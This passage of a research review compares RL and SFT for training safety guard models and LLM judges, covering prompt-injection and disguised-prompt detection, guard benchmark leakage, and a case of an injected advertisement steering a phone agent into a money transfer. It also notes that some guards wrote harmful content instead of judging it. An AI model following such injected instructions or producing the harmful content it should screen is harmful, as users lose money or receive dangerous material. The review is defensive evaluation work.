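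Research may lack an RL judge trained without written reasoning partly because RL should differ little from label-only SFT when the output is a single word, as the second section explained. Such a judge could still help explain the largest result so far, the 33-point lead in MT-RL-Judge. That experiment could be repeated with a GRPO judge allowed to write only "Safe" or "Unsafe" during training. If this judge also dropped to chance on pairs of images, the written reasoning would be the likely source of the lead. If it kept the untrained model's score, RL would have protected that ability without any reasoning.

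## Do RL-trained guard models recognise unseen kinds of harm and new attack styles?

There is less evidence on guard models than on pairwise judges. Two studies from 2026 applied GRPO to guards already trained with SFT, and tested the guards before and after GRPO on material kept out of training. One found a higher F1 after GRPO, while the other found mainly that the guard interrupted harmless behaviour less often. Neither tested a kind of harm that was wholly new to the guard.

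### New harms and new disguises

A guard can miss a harmful prompt because it doesn't classify that kind of request as harmful, or because the wording disguises the request. One prompt in the public test set AegisSafetyTest asks how to live unnoticed in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent. Zheng and colleagues report that ShieldGemma-9B, a Google guard, fails to flag it. They attribute this to its training, which covered only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. The prompt is plainly worded, but trespassing falls outside those categories. Even a guard trained thoroughly on fraud may miss a request for help with fraud if the user presents it as fiction.

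RL could help with unseen harms and new attack styles for different reasons. The base model probably knows that trespassing is illegal, so a training method that changes the base model less should preserve that knowledge. When a prompt is disguised, written reasoning lets the guard restate what the user wants. GRPO can reinforce this only if some of the guard's sampled responses correctly identify the disguised request during training, because the guard learns nothing when they all fail.

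A clean experiment would report results separately for plain prompts about new harms and disguised prompts about familiar ones. WildGuardTest, a benchmark from the research institute Allen AI, separates plain prompts from disguised ones, but it can't identify which harms are new, because that depends on each guard's training.

### RSafe on WildGuardTest

RSafe is the best-known case for RL in guard models. Zheng's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and no SFT on about 10,000 public examples, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each source. The guard wrote four judgements per example. In its prompt, the team listed 18 categories of harm and instructed it to reason before giving a verdict.

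The team then tested RSafe and three guards from other developers on WildGuardTest, which was not in RSafe's training data. In one run, the prompt listed WildGuardTest's own harm categories instead of the original 18. F1 scores are percentages, and the counts in the last two columns are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Guard | F1, all prompts | F1, plain | F1, disguised | Harmful plain prompts caught, of 412 | Harmful disguised prompts caught, of 337 |
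|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 12.0 | 16.3 | 6.9 | 37 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 48.2 | 59.5 | 31.4 | 178 | 63 |
| LlamaGuard-8B | 77.2 | 87.2 | 60.9 | 328 | 159 |
| RSafe | 77.2 | 84.5 | 66.8 | 317 | 175 |
| RSafe, given the test's categories | 82.3 | 89.9 | 71.7 | 357 | 209 |

RSafe ties with LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, over all prompts, but does better on disguised prompts and worse on plain ones. On disguised prompts, it catches about 16 more harmful ones than LlamaGuard and raises about 12 false alarms on the 451 harmless ones, compared with about 26 for LlamaGuard. A lead of that size could be partly due to chance, and RSafe still misses nearly half of the harmful disguised prompts.

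The comparison also doesn't show that RL caused RSafe's lead. LlamaGuard has a different base model and different training data, and the table contains no SFT guard trained from Qwen on RSafe's 10,000 examples. It also omits the untrained Qwen model, so we don't even know how much RSafe's training as a whole changed the results on these prompts.

Giving RSafe a list of the test's own categories raised its F1 by 5.1 points without further training, which is more than the gap between RSafe and LlamaGuard. However, false alarms on disguised prompts rose from about 12 to 36. LlamaGuard might have improved too. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNIGUARD* that LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma can also take written safety rules at run time, but Zheng and colleagues gave the list only to RSafe.

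Those categories were probably not new to RSafe. The 18 categories in its training prompt include "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Misinformation & Manipulation", yet the paper presents a prompt about private information and another about misinformation as examples of harms missing from its training categories. Most of the other harms that RSafe mentions when it reasons with the test's list, such as hate speech, violence, fraud and copyright violations, also have a counterpart in the training prompt. The changed list therefore mostly described familiar harms in different words, which fitted the test's labels better.

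Fitting the labels isn't always the same as better judgement. The privacy example asks for the home address of Clark Kent, Superman's everyday identity. The test labels this as a harmful request for private information, and RSafe agreed once it had the test's categories. With the original list, its reasoning found nothing wrong, which seems the more sensible view of a fictional address. (The paper prints "unsafe" as the verdict in both cases, so either the second verdict is a misprint or it contradicts the reasoning.)

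### What RL added to RSafe

Zheng's team also tested RSafe, a version without RL and a version "without reason" on six other datasets. The listed training data includes the training splits of four of these. The other two, OpenAI's moderation set and XSTest, come from sources not on the list, so they give some evidence on unfamiliar inputs.

| Guard | F1, average over the four familiar sources | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, XSTest |
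|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe without RL | 76.1 | 75.8 | 37.4 |
| RSafe "without reason" | 75.8 | 78.0 | 47.4 |
| RSafe | 83.3 | 76.4 | 81.6 |

RL raised the average score on the familiar sources by 7.2 points, but it raised the score on the OpenAI set by only 0.6. RSafe's training data included OR-Bench, which, like XSTest, focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the 44-point gain on XSTest may not show strong transfer.

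The gain on XSTest also came almost entirely from RSafe flagging fewer harmless answers. Accuracy rose from 76.9 to 97.0 per cent with RL, and F1 rose too. Together, the two measures imply that RSafe caught about as many harmful answers with RL as without it, roughly 7 in every 100 items. On the OpenAI set, accuracy barely changed, from 81.6 to 81.7 per cent.

The paper never defines "without reason". It says the comparison shows that guided reasoning and RL are both necessary, so the label most likely refers to a guard trained by RL to give its verdict directly. That would be a rare example of RL without written reasoning. The guard's average on the familiar sources is no better than that of the untrained model with reasoning, which would suggest that RL achieved little without reasoning. But the label could also refer to SFT on the verdicts, or to a fully trained RSafe that had to answer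 without reasoning, and each meaning would lead to a different conclusion.

### GuardReasoner and hard cases

By contrast, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used far more data and a teacher model in *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples and asked it to write the reasoning that led to each label. They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this text by SFT, then applied DPO to hard cases.

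To find the hard cases, the team sampled several judgements of each training example from the fine-tuned guard, and from other guards fine-tuned on different parts of the data. An example counted as hard if some judgements were right and others wrong. The team paired a right judgement with a wrong one and weighted the DPO loss for that example by

$$\alpha = 1 + \operatorname{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}},\, \gamma),$$

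where $k_{\text{wrong}}$ and $k_{\text{right}}$ count the judgements and Norm scales their difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1. An example that the guards got wrong three times out of four therefore counts for more than one that they got wrong once. Like other results for DPO, GuardReasoner's are not evidence about online RL.

Two of the six benchmarks for harmful prompts, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, contain deliberate attacks. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had F1 scores of 78.8 on ToxicChat and 89.2 on WildGuardTest. WildGuard, an earlier guard from Allen AI trained by SFT, scored 70.8 and 88.9. These figures compare finished guards, so they don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the 127,000 examples with reasoning that GuardReasoner was trained on beforehand.

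They are also poor evidence about unfamiliar attacks, since GuardReasoner's training data included the training splits of both benchmarks. On sources it had not trained on, it often scored lower than older guards. It scored 72.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, where Llama Guard 3 scored 79.7, and 91.9 on HarmBench's prompts, where WildGuard scored 98.9. Neither set contains disguised prompts.

In Zheng's tests, RSafe matched GuardReasoner's average on the four familiar sources with less than a tenth of the training data. Labels alone can therefore be enough to train a guard that starts from a capable model. But the two guards have different base models, so the result doesn't show that RL needs less data than SFT. Sreedhar's team (see the previous section) needed only 5,000 examples to train a good guard by SFT on reasoning.

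### How much public benchmarks overstate

A benchmark's training and test splits usually contain the same styles of prompt, so scores on the test split don't show whether a guard trained on the other split recognises unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure the effect of unfamiliar prompts by running ten released guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study.

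Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy overall, but it judged 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data, which would make their benchmark scores misleading.

The gap is too large to ignore, but the two sets differ in more than novelty. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or as a business task, and only 10 of the 145 are harmless. The public set includes some 500 ordinary conversations that a guard should allow. A guard that allowed everything would therefore score around 40 per cent on the public prompts and 7 per cent on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points without any leak. (The exact make-up of the public set is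 uncertain, because the counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the stated 1,445.)

Showing a leak would require comparing old and new prompts with the same mix of harmful and harmless requests and the same styles of disguise. With only 145 new prompts, each guard's score also has a margin of error of about eight points. A guard with a small gap can still perform badly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two guards that sometimes wrote the harmful content itself instead of judging the request.

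The study compares finished products whose data, base models and training all differ, so it can't show which training method handles new prompts better. Its results do show why a high score on ToxicChat or WildGuardTest is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle future attacks, whether it was trained by SFT or RL.

### Adding RL to a guard that applies new rules

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the stages of training a guard model. The guard, built at the bank Capital One, receives a prompt and a list of safety rules and gives a verdict on each rule. It can reason about every rule, none, or only those it classes as difficult. The team trained two small models, Google's Gemma4-E4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-4B, by SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then by GRPO on another 3,500.

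The test of each stage used about 12,000 prompts, with rules for harm categories that had been held out before the training data was built. The guard chose when to reason. F1 counts each prompt-rule pair as one item.

| Training | Gemma4-E4B, F1 | Gemma4-E4B, rules reasoned about | Nemotron-Nano-4B, F1 | Nemotron-Nano-4B, rules reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 21.9% | 26.8 | 56.2% |
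| SFT | 76.5 | 0.4% | 46.3 | 0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8% | 64.5 | 36.3% |

GRPO added 3.6 points to one model and 18.2 to the other. But the guards had almost stopped reasoning after SFT, and GRPO made them reason again. The table therefore compares an SFT guard that answers directly with an RL guard that reasons about a third of the rules, much like the comparisons in JudgeLRM and MT-RL-Judge.

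Results on the difficult items help to separate the two effects. The team counted an item as difficult if at least one of three larger models often changed its verdict when asked repeatedly. Making the trained Nemotron guard reason on these items raised its F1 from 21.8 to 44.9, while the GRPO guard that chose when to reason scored 44.8. The paper's chart shows forced reasoning only for the untrained and SFT stages, so the 44.9 appears to belong to the SFT guard, although the text attributes the gain to both SFT and GRPO. If so, the SFT guard could already judge difficult items about as well as the GRPO guard when made to reason, and GRPO mainly taught it when to reason.

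Even so, reasoning helped only modestly. During GRPO training, the team compared each guard's verdicts after reasoning with separate verdicts it gave without reasoning. Towards the end of training, when the Gemma guard used reasoning, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 per cent of cases and changed a right one to wrong in about 17 per cent. For Nemotron, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent.

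The team built this comparison into the reward. A verdict that was right only with reasoning scored 1.5, and one that reasoning made wrong received a penalty of 1.25. A right verdict that needed no reasoning scored 1, or 0.8 if the item was easy. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the reasoning, and its grades raised or lowered these amounts. Unlike RSafe, this guard therefore learned partly from a stronger model's grades during RL. Simpler rewards gave nearly the same F1. With neither the comparison nor the grades in its reward, the Gemma guard still reached about 80, but it reasoned about every rule.

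Some of the improvement may also come from extra training on harder prompts rather than from GRPO itself. The 3,500 GRPO prompts had more rules each than the earlier training data and about twice the share of difficult items, and the comparison doesn't include a guard that continued SFT on the same prompts.

### How new the reserved harms were

Kazemi Rad and colleagues sorted about 130 harm categories into 20 groups by the similarity of their names, then held out one category from each group. Unless a group had only one category, the guard therefore trained on other harms of the same broad kind as the one held out. The final test covers categories such as hate speech, drugs, fraud and violence, and some of its prompts come from the same public collections as the training prompts.

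The same automated process also wrote the rules and the reference verdicts for both sets. A human reviewer checked 82 of the written judgements and mostly agreed with the automatic grading, but this check doesn't address how similar the test rules are to the training rules. The experiment therefore tests the guard on new wordings of rules about familiar harms. The result is useful to a company that rewrites its safety rules every few months, but it gives little evidence of how the guard would handle a harm that nobody had thought of when it was trained.

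The test also shows how much the starting model matters. When the team scored whole prompts instead of single rules, the finished Gemma guard reached an F1 of 88.2, while a larger Gemma model with no guard training reached 88.8. The team chose small models because guards in live use have to respond quickly, but a developer who can accept slower responses may get as much from the larger model as from RL.

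### Unfamiliar apps

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) keeps written reasoning the same before and after RL. Its guard watches an AI agent operate a phone and judges each action before the agent carries it out. For example, an advertisement on the screen might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to send money to a stranger. The guard has to block the transfer but allow the same transfer if the user asked for it.

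The team built an environment of 32 apps in which a program records what every action changes, so labelling violations doesn't depend on another model interpreting the screen. They trained two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, first with SFT on reasoning and verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, then with GRPO. Nine apps appeared only in the test.

The GRPO reward depended on when the guard blocked or allowed an action. The guard gained 2 points for blocking the step that would complete a violation and lost 2 for allowing it. Between the first action that the user's request could no longer explain and that final step, blocking and allowing both scored 0. At every other step, the guard gained 1 point for allowing and lost 1 for blocking. It also gained 1 point for correctly judging whether the action itself was unsafe and lost 1 for judging incorrectly.

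| Guard | Violations caught, familiar apps | Violations caught, new apps | Blocked too early, familiar apps | Blocked too early, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 67.4% | 73.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 76.7% | 76.0% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| LFM, SFT | 65.1% | 56.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| LFM, SFT then GRPO | 62.8% | 56.4% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

On the new apps, GRPO cut premature blocking by more than half for both models, from 26 to 12 of 204 cases for the Qwen guard. The number of violations caught hardly changed, with six more for Qwen and one fewer for LFM. Qwen's larger gain in detection occurred only on the familiar apps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adjusted when the guard intervened and refined what it had learned from SFT, without adding new knowledge.

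The LFM guard adjusted partly by letting more through. Across all apps, the share of violations it allowed rose from 22.8 to 30.0 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks it interrupted fell from 24.3 to 16.2 per cent, even though the reward punished a missed violation twice as heavily as a needless block. Sreedhar's RL-trained guards also missed more harmful texts than their distilled versions. RSafe's gain on XSTest came from fewer false alarms, but in that case RL did not reduce detection. RL may be a good remedy for a guard that blocks too much, but an operator who fears missed attacks should measure false alarms and misses separately, because F1 can hide a trade-off between them.

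The Qwen guard did not improve on harmless tasks, because they gave GRPO almost no training signal. After SFT, the guard already allowed nearly all harmless steps, and in 90 per cent of the groups sampled at these steps, every output was "allow". Rewards varied within only 8 per cent of the groups at harmless steps, compared with 96 per cent at steps that completed a violation.

Changing the SFT labels made more difference than RL. With labels from another teacher, GPT-5.6-Luna, the Qwen guard caught 82.8 per cent of violations after SFT alone, compared with 76.2 per cent for the GRPO version trained on Gemini's labels. It also interrupted more harmless tasks (20.5 per cent against 15.7), so it was partly stricter. Removing this guard's running record of what the user had authorised made it worse on both measures, which a change in strictness alone would not do. Detection fell to 73.1 per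 cent and interruptions of harmless tasks rose to 31.9 per cent.

The new apps change the setting, but the harms are much the same as before, such as unauthorised payments and leaked messages. On an outside benchmark, GhostEI-Bench, the guard also cut fully successful attacks on a phone agent from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks. The team tested only the GRPO version on this benchmark, so the SFT version might have done just as well.

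### Varied training data without RL

UniGuard offers an alternative to RL. Pham and colleagues argue that guards fail on unfamiliar inputs because they were trained on only one form of each harm. An attempt to leak protected data may appear as a direct request, as a step in an AI agent's work, or as a message between two agents. A guard trained to detect it in direct requests may miss it in the other two forms.

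The team took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and the log of an agent's actions. They used these to fine-tune a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Without writing any reasoning, the guard converts the input to a list of numbers, called a representation, which a simple classifier labels as safe or unsafe.

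Besides learning the right labels, the guard learns to give different forms of the same case similar representations. For one form $i$ of a case, the loss for this is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $z$ is a representation scaled to length one, $P(i)$ contains the other forms of the same case with the same label, $a$ runs over the other inputs used for comparison, and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.5 and the guard compares a prompt with one other form of the same case and three unrelated inputs. If all four similarities are 0.1, the loss is 1.39. If the similarity to the matching form rises to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.47. A guard that relied on the layout of a chat or a log would find it hard to lower this loss, because the layout changes while the case stays the same.

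Another term in the loss compares the guard's confidence on one form with the probability it gives the right label on the others. This term penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because an overconfident guard might pass a harmful input without sending it to a human reviewer.

The tests covered logs in an unfamiliar layout and safety rules that the guard had not trained on.

| Benchmark | What was unfamiliar | Change in F1 after training |
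|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Layout of the agent's log | +56.6 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Safety rules | +60.5 |
| DynaBench | Safety rules | +18.3 |

Scores on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points on average. The gains on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are far larger than any gain from GRPO in the AdaGuard or MobileGrail experiments. The gain on DynaBench is about as large as the largest GRPO gain in those experiments. UniGuard's training used neither RL nor written reasoning.

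The two largest gains were possible only because the starting guard did very badly. An F1 can rise by 60 points only from a score below 40, whereas a guard that flagged everything would score 67 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. Some of the gain could therefore come from the guard flagging more of these inputs. It did more than flag everything, though, because the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also fell by 35 points. The training data also included agent logs, though in different layouts from ATBench's.

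UniGuard shows that SFT can help a guard generalise to new formats when the training data vary enough, as Lin's team found for puzzles with varied instructions. It can't show that RL is unnecessary, because it doesn't include a guard trained by GRPO on the same data. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with only 1,000 cases. Each method would be used to train one guard on a single form of each case and another on all the forms. If RL helps a guard judge an input regardless of its form, its lead over SFT should be largest when the guards are trained on a single form and smaller when they are trained on all of them.

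## Can a judge trained on today's models assess stronger ones?

A judge often stays in use longer than the models whose answers it was trained on, so it soon has to compare answers from newer models. An early paper by Huang, Bu and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found that fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on data like their training data but generalised less well. Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test, training judges on answers from weak models and testing them on answers from stronger ones. Every judge scored lower on the stronger models' answers. But they tested only SFT and DPO, so the results don't show whether judges trained by online RL would do better.

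### Weak and strong generators

Singh's team used nine open models, called generators, to produce the answers that the judges compare. Each generator answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the four weak generators each got at most 26 per cent of their answers right, and the five strong ones each got at least 42 per cent right. The weak generators were released between June and October 2024 and the strong ones between September 2024 and March 2025, so the strong ones were generally but not always newer.

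Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. The judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The team trained no judge on answers from its own base model, because earlier research had found that models can recognise and favour their own text. The training recipes were SFT, DPO, and a loss that weighted the two equally, all using reasoning from GPT-4o. For each base model and recipe, the team trained one judge on 70,000 weak pairs and another on 70,000 strong pairs. The team tuned the learning rate for SFT but used standard settings for DPO, so better tuning can't explain the cases where DPO did better.

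The weak and strong sets contain the same questions, so differences between questions do not distort the comparison. However, a question qualified only if at least one generator in each group gave a mix of right and wrong answers to it. The test therefore leaves out problems that none of the weak models could solve, which are the problems on which a new model most needs checking.

### Four measures

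Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group $t$ and tested on answers from group $e$, where each group is weak ($W$) or strong ($S$). These are the scores for Ministral-8B trained with DPO, on questions it had not seen in training.

| Judge | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.81 | 29.14 |
| Trained on weak answers | 56.41 | 54.86 |
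| Trained on strong answers | 57.15 | 59.15 |

Singh and colleagues derive four measures from the scores of the two trained judges.

| Measure | Definition | Ministral-8B with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $\text{Acc}_S(J_W) - \text{Acc}_W(J_W)$ | 54.86 − 56.41 = −1.55 |
| RefreshAdvantage | $\text{Acc}_S(J_S) - \text{Acc}_S(J_W)$ | 59.15 − 54.86 = +4.29 |
| BackCompatibility | $\text{Acc}_W(J_S) - \text{Acc}_W(J_W)$ | 57.15 − 56.41 = +0.74 |
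| CompatibilityShift | $\text{Acc}_W(J_S) - \text{Acc}_S(J_S)$ | 57.15 − 59.15 = −2.00 |

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves from old models' answers to new models' answers. RefreshAdvantage is how much more accurate a new judge, trained on the new answers, is than the old judge on those answers. BackCompatibility compares the two judges on the old answers. CompatibilityShift is the change in the new judge's accuracy when it moves from the new answers to the old ones. In this example, the old judge loses 1.55 points when it moves to the new answers. The new judge scores 4.29 points higher than the old judge on the new answers and does no worse on the old ones.

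### Results on mathematics

| Base model and recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
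| Ministral-8B, SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every FutureProof value is negative, but no recipe is consistently best. The smallest loss comes from the combined recipe for Llama, from DPO for Ministral and from SFT for Mistral-24B. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so a difference of two or three points between sets could be due to chance.

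A good FutureProof value doesn't mean that a judge is accurate. Mistral-24B trained by SFT has the best value in the table but judged only 46.6 per cent of the strong pairs correctly. The same model trained with the combined recipe has the worst value but judged 65.2 per cent correctly.

Training on strong answers improved every judge's accuracy on them, by at most 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the recipes that included DPO. Ministral-8B gained 7.6 points with the combined recipe, while the largest gain from DPO alone was Llama's 7.0. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6 to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges gain more from new data, but their table gives 4.4 for that judge. On mathematics, the gains show no clear trend with judge size.

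The training recipe mattered more than the age of the data. When tested on strong answers, a combined-recipe judge trained on weak answers beat an SFT judge trained on strong answers by at least nine points for all three base models. Once the recipe is fixed, though, strong answers are the better training data, since using them gained an average of 4.1 points on strong answers and lost 1.1 on weak ones.

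### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to find

A judge may be less accurate on stronger models' answers because those answers are harder to judge, rather than because it depends on its training data. The base models, which had no judge training that could have tied them to the weak generators, also did worse on the strong pairs, by 3.0 points for Llama, 4.7 for Ministral and 2.7 for Mistral-24B.

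*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge answers from weaker and stronger models. Fifteen models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The same models, without any judge training, then labelled individual answers as correct or incorrect. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges caught a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted a slightly larger share of the right ones. On harder problems, the judges rejected more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently.

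In the train question from the first section, a weak model subtracts the minutes the wrong way round, and a judge can catch this error by checking one line. A stronger model might subtract correctly but miss that the train crosses a time zone. To catch that, the judge has to notice something missing from an otherwise sound calculation.

Using a more capable judge only partly solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve problems better usually judge better too, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. But when the generator was strong, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge sometimes made little difference to the quality of the accepted answers.

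### Separating mismatch from difficulty

Adding two of Singh's measures together removes the difficulty of the answers from the comparison:

$$\text{FutureProof} + \text{CompatibilityShift} = \text{BackCompatibility} - \text{RefreshAdvantage}.$$

Both sides equal

$$\big[\text{Acc}_S(J_W) + \text{Acc}_W(J_S)\big] - \big[\text{Acc}_W(J_W) + \text{Acc}_S(J_S)\big].$$

The first bracket contains the scores of judges tested on the other group's answers, and the second contains their scores on the group they trained on. Each judge and each test set appears once in each bracket, so differences in the judges' overall quality cancel, as does any difference in test difficulty that is the same for both judges. The result is how much a mismatch between training and test hurts the scores, summed over both directions.

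For Ministral-8B with DPO, the sum is −1.55 − 2.00 = −3.55, which also equals 0.74 − 4.29. If the mismatch lowers performance equally in both directions, the drop is about 1.8 points in each.

| Recipe | Sum for Llama-3.1-8B | Sum for Ministral-8B | Sum for Mistral-24B | Average cost in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.2 | −5.3 | −2.8 | 1.7 |
| DPO | −6.8 | −3.6 | −6.6 | 2.8 |
| SFT and DPO | −4.9 | −5.5 | −8.8 | 3.2 |

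SFT judges lose the least accuracy on average, though not for Ministral. This may be partly because some of them learned less from training. Training on weak answers raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on new weak answers by 6.7 points with SFT and 27.8 with DPO, so the SFT judge had a much smaller gain to lose.

Averaged over all nine cases, the mismatch lowers scores by 2.6 points in each direction. The average FutureProof loss is 3.6 points, so the remaining 1.0 comes from the greater difficulty of the strong answers. The average RefreshAdvantage of 4.1 points likewise splits into 2.6 from matching the training data to the test and 1.5 from strong answers being better training material in general. With SFT, the second part was slightly negative, so stronger training answers gave a general benefit only in the recipes with DPO.

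The difference in test difficulty weakens Singh and colleagues' argument that moving from weak to strong answers is a harder shift than the reverse. They base this on the larger losses, but moving to strong answers also means moving to a harder test, and moving to weak answers means moving to an easier one. If the mismatch caused a loss of 2.6 points in both directions and the tests differed in difficulty by 1.0 point, the average losses would be exactly those in their data, 3.6 points from weak to strong and 1.6 from strong to weak.

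Comparing the judges with their untrained base models gives a more optimistic estimate. Training on weak answers raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones, so nearly all of the benefit carried over to stronger generators. By this estimate, the strong answers are about 3.5 points harder, and that difficulty explains almost all of the FutureProof loss. The two estimates differ because the other one assumes that the mismatch lowers accuracy equally in both directions, while this one assumes that the same answers are hard for trained and untrained judges. The experiment can't show which assumption is more accurate.

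### Smaller losses on general knowledge

Singh's team repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields such as law, business and psychology, with only the two Mistral models as judges. The FutureProof losses ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. In both cases, the judges trained with DPO or the combined recipe again gained more from strong training answers than the SFT judges.

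The average loss from the mismatch in one direction was about 1.0 point, compared with 2.7 for the same two base models on mathematics. The team attributes this to new generators causing less trouble on knowledge questions than on questions that need long reasoning. This is plausible, but the judges also trained on only 10,000 MMLU-Pro pairs and learned less from them, so they had less to lose when the generators changed. Mistral-24B with DPO gained 15.9 points over its untrained version on weak MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 27.8 on mathematics.

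### Updating an old judge

A developer can continue training an existing judge on answers from newer models instead of training a new one. Singh's team tested this with DPO on the mathematics problems. They gave the judges trained on weak answers one pass through the strong answers, which took about 1,000 updates, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

| Base model | Test answers | Old judge | Updated judge | New judge, strong answers only |
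|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

The update helped Llama by 3.3 points on strong answers and did almost nothing for the other two. The new judges still led by about 4 points for all three base models. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that updating removes most of the benefit of training a new judge, because RefreshAdvantage falls almost to zero for two of the base models. But the figures they plot compare the updated judge with the old one, so a value near zero means that the update barely improved the judge.

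The team also correctly reports that updating improves FutureProof, but this can mislead. For Ministral, the loss shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4 only because the judge got worse on weak answers while its score on strong ones stayed the same.

These results come from a DPO setting that kept the judge close to its starting point ($\beta = 1.0$). With a looser setting ($\beta = 0.1$), Llama gained 4.5 points on strong answers, but Ministral lost 1.7 and Mistral-24B lost 3.0. A longer update or a mixture of old and new answers might work better, but the experiment included neither, so training from scratch on strong answers remains the better-supported choice.

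### Questions the judge has not seen

New models often come with new benchmarks, so a judge may face unfamiliar questions as well as unfamiliar answers. Singh's team measured the effect of unfamiliar questions by keeping the group of generators fixed and comparing how well judges assessed new answers to training questions with how well they assessed answers to unseen questions.

On mathematics, accuracy fell on unseen questions by an average of 2.5 points with SFT, 5.8 with DPO and 6.3 with the combined recipe. SFT had the smallest drop in five of the six comparisons on mathematics and in all four on MMLU-Pro. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined recipe. The untrained models scored only 0.3 points lower on the unseen questions on average, so those questions weren't noticeably harder.

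Despite the larger drops, DPO often produced the better judge. When trained on strong answers and tested on strong answers to unseen questions, Mistral-24B scored 69.7 after DPO and 47.7 after SFT. Llama was the exception, scoring 40.9 after DPO and 42.2 after SFT.

One likely cause of the drops is that judges remember the correct answers. Each training pair comes with a verdict that reveals the problem's solution, which the judge can look for when the problem returns. Judges scored 4.9 points higher on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones when the new answers came from the group of generators they had trained on, and 3.4 points higher when the answers came from the other group. Most of the advantage remained when the generators changed, as one would expect if the judges knew the solutions.

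Singh and colleagues suggest training judges on the questions they are likely to evaluate. This makes sense for a benchmark that a developer uses repeatedly, but it doesn't help with new problems. A judge's score on familiar questions will also overstate its accuracy on new ones.

### Keeping the training data current

Training a judge on newer models' answers requires correct verdicts on those answers. An answer key provides them for DeepScaleR, but it isn't enough for mathematical proofs, which can reach the right conclusion through a faulty step. As models write longer proofs, fewer people can check them.

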